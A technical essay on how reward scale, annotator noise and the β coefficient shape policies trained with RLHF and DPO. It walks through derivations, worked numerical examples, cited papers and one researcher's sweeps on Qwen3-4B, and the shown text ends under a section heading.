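Real reward models use the same parameters for all pairs, so they can't widen every gap independently, and developers train them for a limited time, which varies. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley-Terry models for one epoch (one pass through the data), on the grounds that such models overfit beyond that. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also describes one epoch as common practice, but cites several recent models that did well with two or more. Its own experiments cover one to three epochs and learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00002. Two teams could train on the same labels within those ranges and get rewards of quite different sizes.

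Few papers measure reward size directly during training. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. A reward model's last layer computes the score from a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. The reward gap between two responses is the product of the length of the last layer's weight vector, the distance between the two hidden states, and how well the direction of their difference lines up with the weights. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the length of the weight vector was still close to 1 after training. In the two 3-billion-parameter models whose hidden states the paper tracked, the average distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses grew steadily over one epoch. The distances also became more variable, with a long tail of very large values.

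Hong and colleagues measured the distance between hidden states, and with a weight vector of length 1 this distance is only an upper limit on the reward gap. But the loss falls both as the distance grows and as the difference between the hidden states aligns better with the weight vector, so the reward gaps have very likely grown too. Xie and colleagues also saw the average distance shift considerably during training, on two datasets and with several variants of the loss.

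The distance between a pair's hidden states also affects how fast its reward gap grows. Xie and colleagues showed that the size of a training update depends on the model's error on the pair multiplied by a term that grows with this distance. Two programs that differ by one faulty line have similar hidden states, so the pair gets a weak update even if the model ranks it wrongly, while a refusal and a harmful answer are far apart and get a strong one. Considering the last layer alone, doubling the distance quadruples how much the first update widens the reward gap. After one epoch, part of the difference between two pairs' reward gaps may therefore come from these distances rather than from utility or annotator noise.

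Their remedy gives less weight to distant pairs and more to close ones. Over five random seeds, it raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by about 5 percentage points but barely changed accuracy on the safety part. This supports the idea that ordinary training under-trains close pairs, although accuracy measures only whether the model ranks pairs correctly, not how large its reward gaps are.

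The evidence on model size has the same limit. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and found that ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, judging by the loss on held-out comparisons. Inflated rewards alone could raise that loss. If annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, the expected loss is 0.58 when A's reward is 1 higher than B's. When it is 3 higher, the ranking is still correct, but the expected loss is 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving both responses the same score. Wrong rankings would also raise the loss, so the result does not show how reward size changes with training length or model size.

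Developers can check for this inflation by collecting new labels on held-out pairs. If the reward model assigns gaps of about 3 to a group of these pairs, but the same annotators prefer the higher-scoring response only 73% of the time, the rewards are about three times too large relative to u/s. Dividing them by 3 brings them back to units of annotator noise.

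## How does reward scale change the strength of the KL penalty?

Dividing a reward model's scores by 3 changes the language model that training produces, even though the ranking of responses stays the same. If β is unchanged, the penalty per nat of KL divergence is three times as large relative to the rewards, so the model stays closer to the reference policy. We can calculate how much closer from the formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective.

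### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, training has to divide a total probability of 1 among the possible responses so as to maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

If a response y gets slightly more probability, the objective changes at the rate

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β.

At the best policy this rate is the same for every response. If it were higher for A than for B, moving a little probability from B to A would improve the objective. Call the shared rate m and rearrange:

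log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − (m + β)/β.

The last term is the same for every response, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 determines it. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. *EXACT* (2026) gives essentially this derivation and adds that the solution is unique, because the objective is strictly concave and so has a single peak.

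Z cancels when we compare two responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes the result in terms of log-odds:

log-odds of A over B under π* = log-odds under π_ref + (r_A − r_B)/β.

Adding a constant to every reward has no effect here, but multiplying every reward by a constant does.

With ideal data, the reward gap between A and B equals the log-odds that annotators pick A over B. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. It uses the annotators' odds unchanged at β = 1 and squares them at β = 0.5. The size of A's advantage affects the policy only through how reliably annotators notice it.

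### Noise and β enter as a product

Replacing r with u/s turns exp(r/β) into exp(u/λ), where λ = β·s. The noise scale s and the nominal coefficient β appear only as a product, so doubling s has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β.

Multiplying every reward by c at a fixed β is equivalent to dividing β by c. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues state this identity in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) and point out that, as a result, two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies. Both models would get the same score on a benchmark that measures only ranking accuracy.

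Some methods try to remove a bias from a reward model, such as a bias toward long answers. Subtracting the part of the reward that depends on length also changes the overall size of the rewards. If the trained model then behaves differently, some of the difference may come from the changed balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

### The two-response example

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write response A or response B, A is better by 2 units of utility, and β is 0.5.

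Careful annotators with s = 1 produce a learned reward gap of 2. Dividing this gap by β gives 4, so training multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, or about 55. Since the odds start at 1 to 1, the trained policy writes A 98% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.60 nats.

Careless annotators with s = 2 produce a reward gap of 1. Dividing the gap by β = 0.5 gives 2, so the odds of A are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the policy writes A 88% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.33 nats.

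The table extends the example to two more values of β.

| β | Careful annotators (s = 1) | Careless annotators (s = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% A, 0.33 nats | 73% A, 0.11 nats |
| 0.5 | 98% A, 0.60 nats | 88% A, 0.33 nats |
| 0.25 | 99.97% A, 0.69 nats | 98% A, 0.60 nats |

Halving β to 0.25 for the careless annotators restores the policy that the careful ones gave at 0.5. In both cases λ is 0.5.

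The difference between 98% and 88% grows much larger when the better response is rare to begin with. If the reference policy writes A only 1% of the time, then at β = 0.5 training on the careful labels raises that to 36%, while training on the careless labels raises it to 7%. This case is probably closer to what developers care about, because training is largely meant to bring out good responses that the starting model seldom writes.

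### Many possible responses

With two equally likely responses, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, however weak the penalty. Real models can write far more responses, so their KL divergence can be much larger. As a rough model, suppose the utilities of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy then shifts the whole curve up by 1/λ, which gives a KL divergence of 1/(2λ²) nats.

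| Effective coefficient λ | Gain in average utility | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Doubling the noise scale at a fixed β halves the gain and divides the KL divergence by four. If two teams used the same β but had noise scales of 1 and 3, the first team's KL divergence would be nine times the second's.

We can also calculate the loss from an unintended λ. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that any policy falls short of the objective's maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. In units of utility, the shortfall is λ times that divergence.

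Suppose a developer wants λ = 0.5. Training with that value gives a reward gain of 2 and a KL divergence of 2, so the objective is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the annotators are twice as noisy as the developer assumed, the effective λ is 1, and the resulting policy scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on the developer's intended objective. If they are half as noisy as assumed, the effective λ is 0.25 and the policy scores 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0, no better than leaving the model untrained.

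The KL divergence grows with the square of the gain, so overshooting by a given factor does more harm than undershooting by the same factor. A developer who replaces careless annotators with careful ones and keeps the old β may therefore do more harm than one who makes the opposite change. The exact figures depend on the bell curve, which is least reliable four standard deviations out.

### A full sweep of β reaches the same policies

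Developers often train with several values of β and keep the model that people like best. Rescaling the rewards does not harm this procedure if s is the same throughout the data. In the table for the two-response example, the policies in the careless column at β = 0.5 and β = 0.25 also appear in the careful column, one row higher. The careless policy at β = 1, which writes A 73% of the time, would appear there too if the table had a row for β = 2. If the table covered all positive values of β, the two columns would contain the same policies. A plot of response quality against achieved KL would therefore show the same curve for both sets of annotators, with different β labels on the points.

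When the noise scale doubles, half the β gives the same policy. A developer who sweeps β on each new dataset therefore finds the same best policy, but copying β = 0.5 to a dataset with a different noise scale produces a different one.

A real sweep covers only a few values. If a team tries 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on data with s = 1, λ ranges from 0.05 to 0.2. With s = 5, the same three settings give λ from 0.25 to 1. The two ranges don't overlap, so the team could miss the best policy on the second dataset without realising it.

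Sweeping β doesn't help when the noise scale varies between prompts. In the earlier example, the utility gap was 2 for the sky question and 4 for the tax question, but the tax question was judged more noisily, so the learned gaps were 2 and 1. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability on each question, the trained model's log-odds are twice as large on the sky question as on the tax question at every β. With the same λ for both questions, they would be twice as large on the tax question instead.

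Suppose again that the target is λ = 0.5, which means log-odds of 4 for the sky question and 8 for the tax question. A β of 0.5 gives the correct 4 for sky but only 2 for tax. Lowering β to 0.125 gives the correct 8 for tax but raises sky to 16. No value of β gets both right, so sweeping β cannot find the intended policy.

### The formula describes the optimum, not the route to it

The equivalence between rescaling rewards and rescaling β applies to the policy that training would reach if it fully maximised the objective. Real training runs stop earlier, and two runs with the same optimum can end with different policies.

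Multiplying both the rewards and β by 10 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes every gradient ten times as large. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10. Many training pipelines normalise rewards partly to control the size of the updates.

Training procedures with the same optimal policy can still produce different results. In a reference reset, the developer stops training, makes the current model the new reference policy and starts another round. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds have the same optimum as one run with a coefficient of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two approaches. They matched on the learned reward, as expected, but the runs with resets achieved significantly higher true reward. The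 optimal-policy formula can't explain that difference, and the paper looks for the cause in the training dynamics.

The argument about scale still holds, since changing s changes the optimum towards which training moves. But halving β when s doubles may not reproduce the earlier model exactly, particularly if the developer doesn't adjust the learning rate.

### Best-of-N sampling depends only on the ranking

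In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses to each prompt from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the outcome depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, so doubling or cubing every reward doesn't change which response is kept.

In the two-response example, the chance that at least one of N samples is A is 1 − 0.5ᴺ, which is 88% for N = 3 and 98% for N = 6. The figures are the same for both sets of annotators, because both reward models rank A above B.

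In best-of-N sampling, N replaces β as the setting that controls how far the output departs from the reference policy, and its meaning doesn't depend on the units of reward. The conventional formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also uses, is log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 16 this gives 1.8 nats, whatever the noise scale. Best-of-N also works when noise varies by prompt, because it never compares rewards across prompts.

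Drawing 16 responses for every answer takes a lot of compute, so *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate the results. Its objective replaces each reward with the probability that a random response from the reference policy would score lower. This probability depends only on the ranking, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change the training objective either, as long as their order stays the same.

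Noise can still harm best-of-N by causing ranking mistakes, especially among the highest scores. Gui and colleagues calculate that about half the responses chosen at N = 64 come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model that overrates a few bad responses can therefore do damage even if it ranks the rest well. Such failures were rare in the real sets of responses they tested, and all occurred in code generation.

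### The case for caution with noisy labels

One could reply that weaker training on careless labels is a good thing, because the model should perhaps move less in response to unreliable annotators. The optimal-policy formula resembles Bayes' rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as a "pseudo-likelihood", the counterpart of evidence. Poor evidence, such as careless labels, should shift a belief less than good evidence does.

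This reply treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness in the data. More labels remove the epistemic uncertainty about whether A is better than B, but not the aleatoric uncertainty about whether the next annotator will misread A.

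Suppose a developer knows that one of two responses is better by 2 units of utility but has no idea which. The reference policy writes each half the time, the annotators have s = 2, and the developer wants λ = 0.5. Under uncertainty, the right policy uses expected utilities. After one label for A, there is a 73% chance that A is better, so the expected gap is 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 2 = 0.92, and the best policy writes A 86% of the time. The table compares this calculation with a Bradley-Terry fit to the same labels, followed by training at β = 0.5.

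| Labels for A and B | Chance that A is better | Best probability of A at λ = 0.5 | Probability of A after a Bradley-Terry fit at β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 and 1 | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| 73 and 27 | almost 100% | 98% | 88% |

Noise justifies some caution when labels are scarce. If the single label had come from a careful annotator with s = 1, the best probability of A would have been 95% instead of 86%. But this reason for caution disappears as labels accumulate. After a hundred labels, the developer should write A 98% of the time, whichever annotators supplied them.

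In contrast, the Bradley-Terry fit favors A most strongly after one label, when its reward gap is infinite unless something else in training limits it, and least strongly after a hundred, when A is almost certainly better. More labels would only fix the policy more firmly at 88%. The comparison with Bayes' rule fails here because a true likelihood becomes more decisive with each new label, while exp(r/β) settles at a value that depends on s.

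*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests that how far to optimise a learned reward should also depend on how much data the reward model was trained on. In its theoretical model, the useful KL divergence grows roughly as log(p·M), where M is the number of training comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 would add about 6 nats to this. Label noise worsens the guaranteed gain from a limited dataset by a constant factor, but it doesn't change this growth. Its effect on the guarantee vanishes as both the dataset and the KL budget grow.

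The paper also tested the prediction by using a large reward model in place of annotators and training smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy version, random errors changed about a third of the labels. The best achievable gain still grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, both for best-of-N and for an idealised form of KL-penalised training. The fit was slightly looser than with clean labels, perhaps because averaging out noise takes more comparisons. The simulated annotators' errors followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the result doesn't cover systematic mistakes.

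*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering confidence in an action when several value-estimating networks disagree about it or when human ratings of it vary. Disagreement between networks should shrink with more data, but variation between ratings may not, so the discount for variable ratings can last indefinitely. The paper justifies this discount by assuming that uncertainty sets an upper limit on how wrong the reward can be. Where that assumption holds, variable ratings are a sign that the reward itself may be wrong, unlike random rating errors that average out.

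The reply is stronger if s reflects disagreement between people. When 73% of annotators prefer A because it suits them and 27% prefer B for equally good reasons, more labels will only confirm the split, and a developer may want the model to keep writing B some of the time. How often it does so would still depend on β. If the model starts out equally likely to write A or B, it will write A 73% of the time with a β of 1, matching the annotators, and 88% of the time with a β of 0.5. But the same 73% could come from annotators who all prefer A and sometimes misread it, in which case nobody benefits when the model writes B.

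## What does beta control in DPO?

Best-of-N doesn't depend on the reward scale because it uses only the ranking. DPO has no separate reward model and no KL penalty in its loss, but it still depends on the reward scale through β, which includes the annotators' noise. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss with the noise scale s fixed at 1. Kruzhilov repeats the derivation without fixing s, which takes no extra steps.

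### The derivation with the noise scale kept in

Suppose a developer wants the policy that maximises average utility minus λ times the KL divergence. In units of utility, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/λ) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives

u(y) = λ · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ · log Z.

Anyone who had the optimal policy could therefore work out the utilities from it, apart from the term with Z. Subtracting B's utility from A's removes that term:

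u_A − u_B = λ · Δ,

where Δ is the log-ratio margin of A over B. Putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λΔ/s) = σ(βΔ), with β = λ/s.

The right-hand side contains only the policy, the reference policy and β, with no utilities or rewards. DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ).

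With unlimited labels for a pair, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) equals the proportion of annotators who pick A. The fitted margin is then

Δ = (log-odds that annotators pick A)/β.

If annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. At β = 0.1 the margin is 10, so the trained model's odds of A over B are about 22,000 times the reference policy's. At β = 0.5 the margin is 2, and the odds are only 7.4 times the reference policy's.

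Careless annotators therefore affect DPO in the same way they affect RLHF. In the two-response example at β = 0.5, the DPO-trained model also writes A 98% of the time with the careful labels and 88% with the careless ones.

### Why λ and s can't be recovered from the loss

A developer with s = 1 who wants λ = 0.1 should set β to 0.1, and so should a developer with s = 5 who wants λ = 0.5. If they train on the same labels, they minimise the same function and get the same model. The final loss can't show which developer has the stronger penalty in units of utility, because it depends on λ and s only through the ratio λ/s.

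Doubling β in DPO could mean that the developer wants to stay closer to the reference policy, or that the developer believes the annotators are half as noisy. Kruzhilov points out that sweeping β can't distinguish these two interpretations without some outside way of fixing the reward scale.

Rafailov and colleagues discuss a different ambiguity in the reward. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards predict the same annotator choices and lead to the same optimal policy.

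Doubling the rewards doesn't produce equivalent rewards under their definition, because with the noise scale s fixed at 1, it changes the predicted picks. If s doubles too, the predicted picks stay the same, but the optimal policy for a given λ still changes. So ambiguity about scale, unlike ambiguity about shifts, affects which model the developer should want.

### When the model can't fit every margin

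The formula for the fitted margin assumes that the network can give every pair its own ideal margin. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the case where it can't. DPO then finds the closest fit the network allows, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. RLHF with the same restricted network can reach a different policy.

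Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable parameter θ. The model's probabilities for the three responses are in the ratio e^θ to e^(−θ) to 1, so raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The annotators' log-odds for that pair are 1, so DPO sets βθ to about 1. At β = 10, θ is about 0.1, and the model produces the three responses with probabilities 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The best response is now less likely than at the start, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97. This happens even with unlimited, correctly modelled labels. If most comparisons had included the second response, θ would have moved in the opposite direction.

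So even if a developer knew s, setting β = λ/s would guarantee the intended policy only for a sufficiently flexible model. Language models are very flexible, but they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and the example doesn't show how large their error is.

### The same margin can go with different KL divergences

RLHF penalizes all of the model's movement away from the reference policy, while DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in each pair. Suppose the reference policy writes A 10% of the time, B 10% of the time and something else 80% of the time.

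| | A | B | Everything else | Margin Δ | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| Policy 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 1.39 | 0.15 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss on this pair at every β. But Policy 2's KL divergence from the reference policy is more than twice as large, and it makes the preferred response less likely than the reference policy does. If the comparisons linked all possible responses, the loss would differ between the two policies. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so β limits the KL divergence only indirectly, through its effect on the margins.

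The meaning of a given β also depends on how the log-probability of a response is calculated. It is normally the sum over the response's tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, but some methods use the average per token. If both responses are 200 tokens long, averaging divides the margin by 200, so a β of 0.1 on sums corresponds to a β of 20 on averages. There is no single conversion factor when the responses differ in length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses separate coefficients for the two versions and warns that calibrating their values does not make the KL regularisation equal.

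### Beta also changes the size of the updates

So far β has determined where training should end up. It also affects how fast training gets there. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

−β · σ(−βΔ).

Training starts from the reference policy, so Δ is 0 and the slope is −β/2. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, halving β halves the first update, just as halving the learning rate would.

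Rafailov and colleagues already had this factor in their gradient formula. Kruzhilov worked out its consequences and measured them. He trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and recorded the average gradient at the start. Increasing β fourfold, from 0.0005 to 0.002, increased the gradient fourfold, from 0.0000041 to 0.0000164. Over a twentyfold range of β, the ratio of gradient to β stayed constant to within about 2%.

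A small β allows a large margin before the loss flattens out, but it also makes each step towards that margin small. These opposing effects probably explain why practical advice on β is contradictory. *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with tighter anchoring to the reference policy, the reverse of the usual interpretation. This is correct for early updates under SGD but not for the minimum of the loss.

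*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions both effects. It warns that a very small β allows the model to move but provides hardly any gradient, and recommends starting at 0.1 and tuning between 0.05 and 0.5. It also lists vanishing gradients among the problems of a large β. But with a large β, the gradient vanishes only once the model has a modest margin in the right direction, not at the start, when Δ is 0. This is how a large β is supposed to keep the model close to the reference policy.

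### Where training stops

Kruzhilov combines the two effects in a simple model. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls to some small size τ. This tolerance stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including random variation between batches, a decaying learning rate and the end of the run. Setting β·σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

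The initial slope is β/2, so when β is below 2τ, the slope is already under the tolerance τ and the model doesn't move. As β increases above 2τ, the final margin rises steeply, peaks when β is about 4.6τ, and then declines. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy only when β is above about 4.6τ.

The formula treats the label as certain. With one label per pair, the loss has no minimum, so the margin stays finite only because training stops. When a pair has many labels and the annotators disagree, with a proportion p picking A, the size of the slope becomes β·(p − σ(βΔ)), which reaches zero at the ideal margin. The table compares that ideal with the margin where the slope falls to 0.0006, for a pair with p = 73%.

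| β | Ideal margin | Margin where training stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 71 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 90 |
| 0.003 | 333 | 41 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the fitted margin is close to the log-odds divided by β, which matches the derivation. At β = 0.002, the model stays at the reference policy, although under the derivation its margin should be the largest in the table. Split labels also widen the range of β in which the model stays at the reference policy. The upper limit of that range is 0.0012 for unanimous labels and 0.0026 for this pair, because the initial gradient is weaker when annotators disagree.

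### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the prediction on 36,299 comparisons from HelpSteer3, using Qwen3-4B and plain SGD. Every run lasted six epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. To estimate the KL divergence, he had each trained model write eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts. He first compared four values of β, with five runs each. The final KL per token was 0.04 nats at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01.

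He then added more values. The table compares some of them with the stopping formula at τ = 0.0006, roughly the value he estimated from this sweep.

| β | Margin from the stopping formula | Measured average margin | KL per token (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
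| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

With ideal data, margins would be proportional to 1/β, so lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 would multiply them by five. They grew by a factor of only 1.6. Lowering β further to 0.0005 should have quadrupled them, but they fell by almost 90%.

The stopping formula does better, but only for the shape of the curve. From β = 0.002 to 0.04, the measured margins are 27% to 33% of the predicted ones. Kruzhilov expects a gap because the formula describes the limit for one isolated pair, while the measurements average over 1,920 varied pairs. Below 2τ, the formula predicts no movement, but the model moved a little. Because he estimated τ from the same runs, the location of the peak isn't independent evidence for the formula. A harder test would be to estimate τ from a single run and predict the rest of the sweep. He describes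 how to do this but doesn't report doing so.

The tolerance also depends on the learning rate. Larger steps make more progress for the same slope, so doubling the learning rate should halve τ and move the peak in this sweep from about 0.00275 to about 0.0014. Neither number is a property of the dataset or of DPO in general.

### Adaptive optimisers hide most of the effect

The usual values of β, from about 0.01 to 0.5, all lie to the right of the peak in this sweep, where raising β does keep the model closer to its starting point. Developers also commonly use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If a change in β halves every gradient, it also halves the divisor, so the update stays the same.

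The cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that a safety constant in the divisor, normally 0.00000001, becomes significant. Kruzhilov calculates that for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, the constant halves the first updates at a β of about 0.00000065 and reduces them by a tenth at about 0.000006. The β at which the constant becomes significant falls during training as the gradients grow.

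His experiments with AdamW, a variant of Adam, fit the calculation. At β = 0.000001 and below, Qwen3-4B stayed near the reference policy for six epochs, while at 0.001 it clearly learned. The result confirms the mechanism but has little direct bearing on practice, because nobody would choose such a small β for ordinary training.

Rafailov and colleagues also used an adaptive optimiser, RMSprop. Their default β was 0.1, and they raised it to 0.5 for a summarisation task without changing the learning rate. That would have made the first updates five times as large with SGD, but with RMSprop it probably changed their size very little and mainly affected the margin at which the loss flattened out.

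Most DPO variants have the same factor of β in their gradients, but in IPO a smaller β makes the first update larger. IPO's loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))², which has a slope of −1/β at the start of training. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO under SGD and keeps the same β and learning rate could therefore get a very different first step.

### Equal losses, different models

Because β and Δ enter the loss only as a product, the margin on a pair can't be inferred from its loss unless β is fixed. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. At β = 0.001, a margin of 100 gives a loss of 0.644, which is not far below the starting value of 0.693, even though the model has moved as far on that pair as in the first case.

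Kruzhilov uses two sets of runs on UltraFeedback to show how misleading this can be. He again trained Qwen3-4B with SGD for six epochs, four times in each set. One set had half the β and twice the learning rate of the other, so the first updates changed the margins at the same rate in both.

| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
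| Final KL per token (nats) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, prompts with every instruction followed | 78.2% | 79.8% |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check. The judge here was Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, so the exact win rates call for some caution, but a gap of 14 points is large compared with the variation between runs. The model that moved further performed worse. Validation loss would have been almost no help in choosing between these two settings.

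The losses coincide because the run with the larger β is ahead at first in terms of βΔ and slows down earlier, which lets the other run catch up. This doesn't always happen within the length of a run. Kruzhilov repeated the comparison on other datasets and models, mostly with a single run per setting:

| Dataset and model | Ratio between the two βs | Largest gap in validation loss | Ratio between the KLs |
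| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.005 | 2.9–4.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.003 | about 10 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 3 | 0.008 | 6.2–8.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.030 | 1.8–3.1 |

The loss curves separated visibly on HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset. The HelpSteer3 ratio of 10 is unreliable because its denominator is a KL of only 0.008 nats.

These runs also roughly test how β affects the KL divergence once the learning rate compensates for smaller gradients. In the bell-curve model of utilities, halving β would quadruple the KL at the optimum, and dividing β by three would multiply it by nine. The KL increased somewhat less than this on UltraFeedback and far less on HH-RLHF. The runs may not have reached the optimum, so a close match would have been surprising. But the smaller β gave the larger KL in every case, as the usual interpretation predicts.

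### A loss that separates the step size from beta

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting value of the loss and divide by β:

normalised loss = (−log σ(βΔ) − log 2)/β.

Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't change which model has the lowest loss, but the slope becomes −σ(−βΔ), which is −1/2 at the start for every β. By the stopping argument, the margin is then proportional to 1/β, so it has no peak, and there is no range of small β in which the model doesn't move.

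The change is equivalent to rescaling the learning rate under SGD. With β = 0.01, training with the normalised loss at a learning rate of 0.00001 takes the same steps as ordinary DPO at 0.001. Kruzhilov checked this on HelpSteer3 with eight runs of each version. The length-adjusted win rates were 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for the normalised loss, and the difference was not statistically significant. He presents this as a check of the equivalence and does not claim that the new loss trains better models.

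The normalised loss distinguishes runs that the ordinary loss can't. At βΔ = 1, it is −38 for β = 0.01 and −19 for β = 0.02. In a shorter version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final normalised training losses were −17.5 and −9.0 respectively.

Kruzhilov concludes that normalised losses are comparable across β. This holds for measuring how far the margins have moved, but not for choosing β. The loss can't fall below −log 2/β, which is −69 for β = 0.01 and −35 for β = 0.02, so a smaller β allows lower losses. In the UltraFeedback runs with the normalised loss, the setting with the lower loss again had the lower win rate, 49.4% against 63.4%.

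The same caution applies to another measure he uses, which scores held-out pairs with β set to 1, whatever value was used in training. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, scores on this measure were best at the values of β where the KL divergence was highest. A model scores well by separating the two responses in a pair, whether or not its own writing has improved.

At β = 0 the normalised loss becomes −Δ/2, which is linear in Δ. Its gradient with respect to Δ is therefore the same for every pair and doesn't shrink as the margin grows. Kruzhilov tried this setting and found it less stable than any positive β.

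The evidence comes from one author's experiments on models of up to 4 billion parameters. All of them used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The factor of β in the gradient comes from differentiating the loss, so it appears in any model. But the position of the peak and the size of the differences in KL and win rate could be quite different with full fine-tuning or larger models.

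### What retuning the learning rate can undo

The ambiguity that comes from the optimiser is fairly easy to remove. A developer using SGD who halves β can double the learning rate, or use the normalised loss without changing it. Adam makes most of this correction automatically at ordinary values of β. With the correction made, a smaller β again means larger margins and, in all of Kruzhilov's matched comparisons, a larger KL divergence.

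Tuning the optimiser doesn't remove the statistical part of β's effect. Two developers with s = 1 and s = 5 who both set β to 0.1 on the same labels compute the same gradient at every step, so any change to the optimiser affects both models identically. Adjusting the learning rate can help either developer reach the policy defined by β = 0.1, but they can't use it to tell whether that policy corresponds to a λ of 0.1 or 0.5.

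In practice the two shares are harder to separate than this suggests, because most pairs have only one label. Neither version of the loss then has a minimum that a sufficiently flexible model can reach, so the margin depends on the learning rate and the length of the run as well as β. For such a dataset, even a developer who knew s exactly couldn't calculate the effective coefficient from β alone.

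## Should noisier labels be met with a smaller or a larger beta?

Suppose a developer has tuned β on one set of labels and then buys a second set, for similar prompts, from annotators who judge less carefully. The relation β = λ/s is a reason to lower β, but the new labels are also less reliable, which is a reason to raise it. These two arguments start from different premises, both of them reasonable.

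### Lowering beta to keep the same policy

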